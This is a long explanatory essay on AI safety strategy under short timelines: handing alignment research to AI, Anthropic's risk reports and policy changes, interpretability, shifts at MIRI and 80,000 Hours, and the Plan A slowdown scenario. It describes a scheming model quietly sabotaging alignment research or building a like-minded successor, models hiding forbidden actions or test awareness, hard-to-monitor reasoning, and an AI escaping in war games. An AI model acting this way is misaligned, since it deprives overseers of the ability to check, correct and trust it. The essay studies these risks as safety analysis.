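Hobbhahn acknowledges the plan's weaknesses, comparing it to adding brakes to a car without considering seatbelts or airbags. He also notes that a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might not accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning either. He mainly asks AI companies to publish their own detailed plans for others to criticise.

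### Handing alignment research to AI

The plan is to build a roughly human-level AI that people can trust enough to do alignment research, rather than to align superintelligence directly. That AI would then help align the next model, and so on. Hobbhahn imagines such a system compressing a hundred years of human safety research into less than a year.

The attraction of having AI do the research is that human researchers almost certainly can't do enough by 2028, while AI labour will be plentiful. If AI makes models more capable very quickly, only research that speeds up as well has much chance of keeping pace. Trusting a human-level system is also easier than trusting a superintelligence, because people can still follow most of what it does.

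How much the strategy can achieve depends on the speedup. At a hundred years of research per year, a three-month delay allows 25 years of safety work. At the tenfold speedup in Hobbhahn's second condition, it allows two and a half years. Both figures assume that leaders use the AI for safety rather than to extend their lead.

The main objection is that the strategy is circular. Developers need AI's help because they don't know how to align it, but they can rely on that help only if the AI is already aligned well enough. A scheming model could do its alignment research slightly badly, or design a successor that shared its goals, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. People might not notice, because alignment research is often hard to check. For example, an experiment can show that a model behaved well in a test, but not how it will behave once it has the power to misbehave.

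Small risks of failure could also add up when each generation of models aligns the next. If each generation had a 95% chance of success, and nobody caught the failures, ten generations in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time.

The circle is easier to break if the first models are unable to deceive their developers for long. Trust would depend on what the models can't do, which is easier to measure than their goals. They could do useful research, and people could use the results to examine stronger models before handing the work over to them. This is probably the best version of the strategy, but it requires a period in which AI is good enough at research to help and still too weak at deception to mislead developers for long. Nobody knows how long that period will last, or whether companies will recognise it at the time.

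### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic's documents provide the fullest public evidence of how close a company has come to meeting the second condition. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It bases these claims on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, an examination of the actual training process and tests of the finished models. For research that a model deliberately does badly, it makes the weaker claim that the company would probably prevent a catastrophe.

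Anthropic says these judgments could be wrong because models may hide more ability than the company believes, change suddenly as they grow, or recognise tests more often than it thinks. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is a useful check on the reasoning but also a small example of the circularity problem.

Outside checking was limited too. Three METR researchers wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future because Anthropic had just announced more access for independent evaluators.

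Anthropic has also set dated safety goals and begun to automate some safety work. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method, probably automated, for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) related to biological and chemical weapons. The method was meant to be at least as good at this as the hundreds of people in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The result shows that AI can speed up some safety work a good deal. But finding jailbreaks is among the easier kinds of safety work to hand over to AI, because a developer can usually tell whether a jailbreak has worked.

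Hobbhahn's first condition seems further from being met. In November, Lifland and colleagues still thought China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher.

Hobbhahn's assumption that no company would accept more than a short delay may be out of date, at least judging by what leaders say they want. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier AI development. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes the essay as a real reversal, prompted partly by AI's growing role in building its own successors. Two years would be eight times the delay in Hobbhahn's thought experiment, though Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down.

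Critics doubt that carrying out such plans better would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic's approach looks good to anyone who thinks the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them. If the problems are well beyond those methods, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

### Interpretability research that pays off within 18 months

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, and it might let researchers avoid relying on what a model writes about its own motives. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.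 A Google DeepMind team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe giving up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems that must be solved for AGI to go well.

Lindsey's reasons come from current models. Some had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking". Readable reasoning, which Hobbhahn hoped to preserve, is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This also weakens the argument that models can't deceive their developers for long, because that argument depends partly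 on models having to write out their reasoning.

One of the more promising new tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first copy turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards closer reconstructions, so the first copy learns to put more of the information into words.

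During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Such hidden awareness could make a safety test misleading. But the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require its descriptions to be true accounts of the model's reasoning, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. Lindsey's team already uses such tools to monitor models at Anthropic, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

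Eighteen months after the announcement is June 2028. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives during 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, the slower half of this work could come too late to help people decide whether to trust that AI.

The older goal of explaining models completely is a candidate for deferral in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense, like screening drugs by hand, because automated researchers might one day do it far faster. But doctors can test a drug on patients without trusting the AI that designed it, whereas people would most need an AI's explanation of how AI systems work when they could no longer check it themselves.

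## How AI safety organisations changed course

Since 2024, several organisations have made larger changes than Anthropic's interpretability team did, abandoning whole research programmes, subjects or promises. Short timelines explain only some of these changes.

### MIRI turns from research to persuasion

MIRI has changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2017 it began an engineering-heavy research programme, but by December 2020 its leaders judged that the programme had largely failed.

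In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It had also found the public and officials more receptive in 2023 than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of.

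The difficulty of alignment seems to have mattered more than short timelines in MIRI's change of course. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, thought people should not attempt technical alignment at all until they had found ways to make humans smarter. Short timelines were not the main cause, since MIRI said it already had them, although GPT-4 made some of its staff more pessimistic. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put AGI nine years away, long enough to start a research programme.

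Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a note to the update, arguing that research was still what MIRI could do best, especially research regulators could use to set safety standards. She expected more from persuading AI companies than from new regulation over the next one to three years. Her doubts about regulation have held up well in the United States, which still had no binding national rules for frontier models almost three years later. One reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, which is too few to show that the problem is hopeless. Scientific progress can also be sudden, as with special relativity.

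In May 2024, MIRI (2024) said its new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It set up a communications team and a team for technical research on governance. A member of the communications team said on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, but much less than before. The shift was also a large part of why the institute had looked quiet in 2024. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published their case as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No major power had agreed to a shutdown by December 2026.

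### 80,000 Hours bets on AGI by 2030

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, named short timelines as a reason for focusing more on AGI. Bowerman (2025) announced the change on 20 March 2025 in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The version on the organisation's own site, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, gives as the first reason that AGI is "plausible" by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also argues that people have a limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms become settled.

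80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so it changed mainly by cutting back its other work. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and do less to build the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. It would keep its old articles online and continue to list other jobs, but be more selective about them. Work on pandemics could still qualify if AI made them more likely. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that other causes would get less attention, and hoped that someone would start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

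80,000 Hours called the change a bet and said it would look for signs that the bet was going wrong, but its announcement didn't say what those signs would be. A forum commenter, untanglerfish, suggested that it commit in advance to returning to its old focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a set amount or models failed a chosen test by 2030. Such a commitment would have been useful within months, because when forecasters pushed back their predicted dates that summer, outsiders couldn't tell whether the shift was large enough to affect the organisation's plans.

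The Centre for Effective Altruism, which belongs to the same movement, chose to keep promoting general principles instead of concentrating on AI.

### Forethought, the AI Futures Project and the funders

Forethought's predecessor, the Forethought Foundation, supported academic research, mainly in philosophy and economics, on how to do the most good. By early 2025 Forethought was focused on the transition to very advanced AI. Its reasons had as much to do with how fast AI would drive progress as with when, since a century of progress in a decade would strain institutions just as badly if that decade began in 2040.

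The AI Futures Project added planning and advocacy to its forecasting. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario showing the plan it favours. In September it testified to the Senate, and by November its forecasters were calling on companies to pause. The group has kept publishing forecasts, but forecasters who also campaign for a policy will find it harder to convince sceptics that their dates are impartial. That makes the group's habit of publishing its models and errors more important.

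In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of AI safety, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. MIRI had already cut back its technical work, so people who took AI risk equally seriously still disagreed about whether research could succeed in time. That November, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, mainly to work with more donors, a reason unrelated to AGI timelines.

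### When it pays to work as if AGI is near

An organisation can reasonably concentrate on early AGI without thinking it the most likely outcome. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the point, and none of these organisations has published them. Suppose that a year of work aimed at early AGI does three units of good if AGI comes early and none if it comes late. A year of long-term work does one unit if AGI comes late and none if it comes early. If *p* is the chance of early AGI, the two are equally good when

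3*p* = 1 − *p*

which gives *p* = 25%. Above that, early-AGI work does more good on average. On these numbers, 80,000 Hours needed to think AGI by 2030 plausible, but not probable.

The threshold depends on the multiple of three, which is a guess. With a multiple of *m*, the threshold is 1/(*m* + 1). It also changes under different assumptions about what happens when the bet is wrong.

| Assumption | Early-AGI work does more good if *p* is above |
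|---|---|
| It does three times as much good | 25% |
| It does nine times as much good | 10% |
| It does the same amount of good | 50% |
| It does half as much good | 67% |
| It does three times as much good, and half a unit if AGI is late | 14% |
| It does three times as much good, but costs one unit if AGI is late | 40% |

A high multiple is easiest to defend when few people are working on the problem and decisions are still open. It is harder to defend for work that cannot succeed in the time available, and MIRI thinks this is true of most alignment research. The multiple also falls as more people take up the same work. If the good done by each kind of work grows with the square root of the effort, the best split at *p* = 25% is half and half, and even at *p* = 50% a tenth of the effort should go to long-term work. These diminishing returns matter more for the whole field than for one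 small organisation, which can specialise completely if others cover the rest.

A student who began a five-year doctorate when 80,000 Hours announced its change would not finish until 2030, so short timelines are a reason for such a student to look for a quicker route. 80,000 Hours partly allowed for this by planning more headhunting, which can place people who already have the right skills. If it let its knowledge of other causes go out of date, it could not reverse the change within a few months.

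The last row of the table accounts for burnout and lost credibility. Staff may be able to work in emergency mode for three years, but probably not for fifteen. If AI stalled at an impressive but limited level, people might also stop trusting an organisation that had told them to change careers because of AGI. MIRI runs a similar risk. One reader of its update warned that if alignment research appeared to succeed over the next few years, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings about AI.

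The bets could also all fail together. If five organisations make independent bets, each with a 40% chance of failure, all five fail about 1% of the time. If the bets all depend on the same assumption about AGI, all five fail 40% of the time. AI safety organisations tend to read the same forecasts and argue over the same METR chart, so their bets are closer to the second case. A defender can answer that most of the world still plans as if AGI were far away, so a few small organisations betting the other way help balance humanity's overall effort. That is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but not for long-term AI safety work, which hardly anyone outside the field would do.

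### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

While these organisations were acting with more urgency, Anthropic weakened a promise it had made for this period. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a version without that commitment.

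Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company's announcement adds that the capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to call them safe but didn't prove them dangerous. By the time a longer laboratory study was complete, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and said one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It did not give a forecast of AGI as a reason, though rapid progress made the ambiguity worse.

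Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, compare the old and new policies.

| Subject | Old policy | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above an acceptable level | Pause development and release | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
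| AI able to replace an entry-level researcher | Explain in writing how the company had made the risks acceptable | No such commitment |
| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | An overall risk report every three to six months, and public safety goals |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. Its old promise to pause was also weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and a later version extended this to cases where any competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and concluded that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it wouldn't follow. They add that the company had failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding.

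Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that possibility was becoming harder to rule out confidently. The new policy then dropped that threshold. This fits the company's complaint that its thresholds were ambiguous, but the timing also gives critics reason to suspect that it removed a rule just as the rule was about to apply. These explanations may both be true. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, though this does not oblige it to do so.

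Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies more reason to weaken them further. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a retreat across the industry. The retreat fits that cycle, but other companies faced the same competition and might have retreated anyway.

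### The statement against Anthropic, and a delay

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" and "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the centre also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, abandoning its commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

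More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included MIRI's Nate Soares and the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop frontier development, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI. People with such different aims could agree that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its reputation, and that one company shouldn't gather so much power, without agreeing on when AGI would arrive or what to do about it. The signatories ask people to reject the company's attempt to amass power but propose no rule for Anthropic or its rivals to follow.

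The claim that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, since the company published a long explanation. The charge that the company is racing is harder to answer. Dario Amodei replies in general terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. The share sale still raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

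Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic slowed down after all on 30 November, delaying training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft. The company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company might extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

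Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the same decision as a delay to the model's release and a limit on its use by employees. A company that only postpones a release can keep using the model for research, whereas delaying training or restricting internal use would slow the feedback loop.

The delay shows that Anthropic can pause, at least briefly, without having promised to. But the company chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether the safety work is good enough. Under the old policy, it would at least have had to meet standards it had published beforehand. Six weeks is also a large part of any lead it may have, since the top American companies were no more than two months apart in 2025. Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wants governments to make the whole industry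 slow down.

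## Proposals to slow down or halt by agreement

The most detailed plan for slowing the whole industry is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which then arrives in 2040. The group says it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

The scenario is subtitled "Plan A" because its authors recommend the deal but don't predict it, though they do try to predict what would happen if governments adopted it. They put the chance of something like the deal at 5–20%, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted it.

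### From the deal to superintelligence

The deal has four parts. Governments forbid rapid intelligence explosions. Companies publish their AI research, including training methods and ongoing records of what their research data centres are doing, but keep model weights and customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders. If the deal breaks down, the two powers destroy the data centres built since it began.

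| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal and stop training new models for about six months while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in inspected data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at about the level of top human experts and put these AI systems to work on alignment |
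| 2040 | Governments give AI they consider fully aligned the final say over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the advice as "slow everything down", but life in the scenario changes very quickly. By 2032–33, economic output is growing by about 85% a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Governments pay everyone, including those with jobs, a citizens' dividend.

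The long pause comes when AI systems match top human experts, because the authors think people can still control systems at that level with fairly ordinary methods, even if the systems aren't fully aligned. Billions of copies could then do alignment research much faster than people. If the copies don't solve alignment, the pause continues.

Kokotajlo wanted all research made public, but some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He argues that an auditor who visits once a month leaves a company a month to break the rules, and may not recognise a dangerous experiment that the company describes as safety work. If the research were public, rival companies could spot the problem and would have good reason to complain. He also thinks publishing all research is probably the part of the proposal that governments are least likely to adopt.

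### Finding the chips

Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing. Plan A relies on the huge number of chips that AI progress takes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the steps:

1. The few factories that can make AI chips sell them only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries watch the factories.
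2. Investigators look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and sales records lead to others.
3. The governments move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.
4. Monitoring devices in those data centres record what the chips are doing.

The authors estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips this way.

Engineers would need another year or two to finish the monitoring devices. Kokotajlo says governments could start without them by sending people to every data centre to check by touch that the chips are cold and therefore not running, though chips that are off can't serve customers. He would rather have equipment ready that lets existing data centres run finished models but not train new ones. Developing and making the first hardware might cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would then add 0.1–1%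 to the price of each new data centre.

Smuggling makes chips harder to count. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reported that the scale of chip smuggling into China was uncertain, partly because the office that enforces American export controls was underfunded. Smuggling could ruin a deal even if both governments wanted it, because China couldn't prove that it had no secret project if it didn't know where its smuggled chips were.

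### What a country could do with the missing 1.5%

In one branch of the scenario, China hides chips equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s beneath a hydroelectric power station. The world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, and around half are used for AI research. The open projects therefore have about 200 times as much research compute as the hidden one. The authors calculate that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

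Kokotajlo has a further argument for people who find this too optimistic. If a hidden project with so few chips could build superintelligence in two years, then without a deal, companies with hundreds of times as many chips could build it in a few months. A faster takeoff would therefore make a deal harder to enforce, but it would also make not having one more dangerous. This is a good reason to want a deal, but it doesn't make the deal less vulnerable to cheating.

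The estimate of a decade depends a lot on how quickly algorithms improve, because a covert project can copy whatever the open projects publish. The table uses invented rates of improvement to show how long it would take before 500,000 chips could do the work that 100 million could do when the deal began.

| Yearly gain in efficiency from copied algorithms | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13 |
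| 2 times | 8 |
| 3 times | 5 |

In the scenario, the open projects were about a year from superintelligence at that point, so at the fastest of these rates a covert project might reach it in the mid-2030s. This is one of the main reasons Plan A raises capability mostly by adding chips and tries to limit algorithmic progress.

If the United States and China each hid the same percentage of their AI chips, China would have more reason to worry. In the scenario, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal, and China has about 8%. If each hid 1.5% of its own, the United States would have 2.4 million hidden chips and China would have 240,000. The assumption that the Chinese project has 500,000 is therefore fairly cautious.

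A more basic objection is that someone might discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this likely, and wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research instead of requiring companies to publish it. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stronger measures if governments would take them. Another commenter pointed out that if each country's officials sat in the other's laboratories, both governments would learn of such a discovery, and either could then use it secretly.

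Others doubt that the long pause could hold. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that millions of AI systems as good as top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years. Plan A would guard against this by running the systems in monitored data centres, where outsiders could detect a forbidden training run. But an idea can be much harder to detect than a training run, and a covert project that obtained the right one might need far less than a decade to build superintelligence. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

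### The danger of a breakdown, and compute destruction

Chip factories keep working during the slowdown, so if the deal collapses, companies can race with far more compute than they had before it. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how much this matters. The authors of Plan A estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by a factor of *C*, the explosion is faster by a factor of

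5^(log₁₀ *C*)

| Year of breakdown | Growth in compute since about 2030 | Intelligence explosion faster by | A one-year explosion would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | Two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

A company that broke the rules could also start using every published algorithm that governments had banned as too dangerous.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the United States and China could each destroy the other's new data centres. Each country's new chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other country. The United States would also put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada, so that either side could seize or destroy the chips without bombing the other's homeland. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and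 Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), though here both states would agree in advance to be vulnerable.

Davidson doubts that enforcement would work. If an intelligence explosion takes only days, inspectors have to notice it and destroy the chips almost at once, and the cheat may already have copied its model elsewhere. He worries most that no one would give the order, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own in return. Fear of retaliation helps to prevent nuclear attacks, but here it would keep the victim from punishing the cheat. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild, and by then these might make up most of the economy.

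Kokotajlo agrees that destroying data centres would have a huge cost, and he wants it to, so that nobody does it over a lesser dispute such as a tariff. He expects governments to do it only if they fear something even worse. If they were merely uneasy, they might let a rival go ahead, but by then everyone would have had several more years to study the risks. He considers that outcome much better than today's race.

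That reply is convincing for someone who thinks today's race will probably end in disaster. Davidson points out that it is weaker for someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion anyway, because Plan A could build up enough chips to cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. To make the threat to destroy data centres more believable, Davidson suggests programming very reliable AI systems to carry it out without waiting for human approval. A false alarm could then wipe out much of the world economy before anybody could stop it.

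He leans towards a different version of the plan, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories but let algorithms improve slowly. If the agreement then broke down, the result would be less explosive, and governments could still allow more chips later. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable, but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. New kinds of AI may also break existing safety methods, whereas plentiful compute would let developers use designs that are safer but ten times less efficient. Better algorithms would also help covert projects most, so each version of the plan makes one kind of cheating easier.

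Davidson also worries about China. By 2040 the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% to 35%, while the Chinese share rises from 8% to 20%. Destroying the new data centres would restore the old ratio of ten to one, but Chinese companies would keep everything they had learned from public research.

### The alternatives to Plan A

The scenario also sketches four other courses an American president could take.

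| Plan | What the United States does | Time it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets companies race as fast as they can | None |
| C | Regulates them, but only as far as its lead over China allows | A few months |
| B | Does the same, and sabotages Chinese AI | More than C, if the sabotage works |
| A | Makes a deal that each side can check | About ten years |
| S | Joins other countries in shutting AI development down | As long as the agreement lasts |

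In the sketches of B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check whether Americans are complying with the agreement.

Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because he doubts that a complete shutdown would last. A shutdown would also give up the benefits of AI, and a covert project would eventually overtake everyone else if nobody else made progress. He might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that a shutdown agreement could hold for decades.

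His team has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In a fair number of them, the United States and China agree to shut AI down, but usually only after an AI has escaped. About ten games began with both countries already interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but some still failed. In roughly two, governments restricted compute without opening up research, alignment made little progress, and a new administration then let companies race. Role-play by willing participants is weak evidence about real governments, but it suggests that a slowdown helps little unless someone uses the extra time.

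### Would governments agree, and would they choose well?

Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side, which would give them little reason to sign an agreement. He expects them to change their minds if they conclude that the American advantage in chips will last. Anthropic likewise thinks China is most likely to engage on safety if America keeps that advantage, and wants tighter export controls. Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely so far, partly because smuggling makes chips harder to count, and he would either enforce them properly or repeal them. These views are compatible, since well-enforced controls would preserve the American lead without scattering chips that nobody can find.

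Inspection can establish what a company is doing, but people still have to decide whether it is safe. The authors most fear that regulators will approve something dangerous. In one scenario, a Chinese company develops AI that learns continuously on the job, which makes it much more capable but breaks existing safety methods. Everyone can see the research. The Chinese regulator thinks it is safe. American officials disagree but aren't frightened enough to destroy the world's data centres, so they threaten tariffs. If the regulator is wrong, the deal ends in catastrophe even though it worked as designed. Kokotajlo says that any plan to build superintelligence has this problem, and that people who can't accept it should choose Plan S.

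The plan would also give governments a lot of power over computing. Kokotajlo rejects the common complaint that it creates a global regulator, because each country would regulate its own companies. He thinks slower progress and public research would make a dictatorship less likely, since no leader could secretly build a far superior army of AI systems. His argument is fairly persuasive for the first few years. Later, as ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous AI, governments might have to monitor far more than a few hundred data centres. The plan says these wider controls might become necessary if consumer demand for compute grew quickly, and readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about them. Alexander wants the slowdown to achieve its aims within a few decades, partly to avoid such controls.

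Another reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what harm the plan would do if Narayanan and Kapoor were right and AI was going to advance slowly anyway. A ban on intelligence explosions would do little harm if none was coming, but companies would still have lost their trade secrets, and the two powers would have put much of their computing within reach of a rival's troops. Governments could limit that harm by preparing the inspections now and waiting for stronger evidence before moving any data centres.

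### The case for a complete halt

MIRI thinks the kind of slowdown in Plan A is too risky. It wants countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment needed to restrict dangerous AI work. They would then use it to halt frontier development everywhere. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what was used to train GPT-4, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. People could keep using existing AI.

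A limit on compute alone would not last long. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would, after about four years, achieve what takes 10²⁶ now. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to enforce. This addresses the commenter's fear of a breakthrough on modest hardware, but it means monitoring researchers as well as chips. MIRI concedes that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty.

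Supporters of a halt also have to explain how people would use the time. A Plan A collaborator from the nonprofit Lightcone would prefer to gain more than 25 years, or to restrict compute heavily enough to gain 15 to 30. Another commenter wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent, as MIRI's leaders do. Kokotajlo thinks that raising everyone's intelligence by that much would be very unlikely even in 60 years, and that a few brilliant people might build superintelligence faster.

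The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is less detailed than Plan A and has attracted much wider support. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. A supporter of Plan A could also sign it, since Plan A delays superintelligence until researchers think they can align it. The statement does not mention chips, inspections or who would judge whether scientists agreed, so its support is better evidence that people want limits than that they could agree on specific ones.

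### Slowing American companies first

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Kokotajlo has since said he wishes Plan A had begun with American regulation. China would be more likely to take seriously an offer from a country that had already restrained its own companies, and the risk would start to fall before negotiations ended.

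His group set out four possible rules that August in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

| Rule | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop improving frontier models | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | They could store up training data for later |
| Set shares of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for public safety research | It gains most of its time early, when time is less valuable |
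| Use only older AI for AI research | Models must have finished training at least nine months before | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit the risk | No company may create more than a 1% existential risk per month | Assessors may be wrong, or a government may use the rule against a company it dislikes |

The second rule would leave 5% of compute for making models more capable, compared with perhaps half today. Regulators wouldn't need to decide whether the safety research is really about safety, because it would be published. A company that used the 25% for safety to improve its products would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors.

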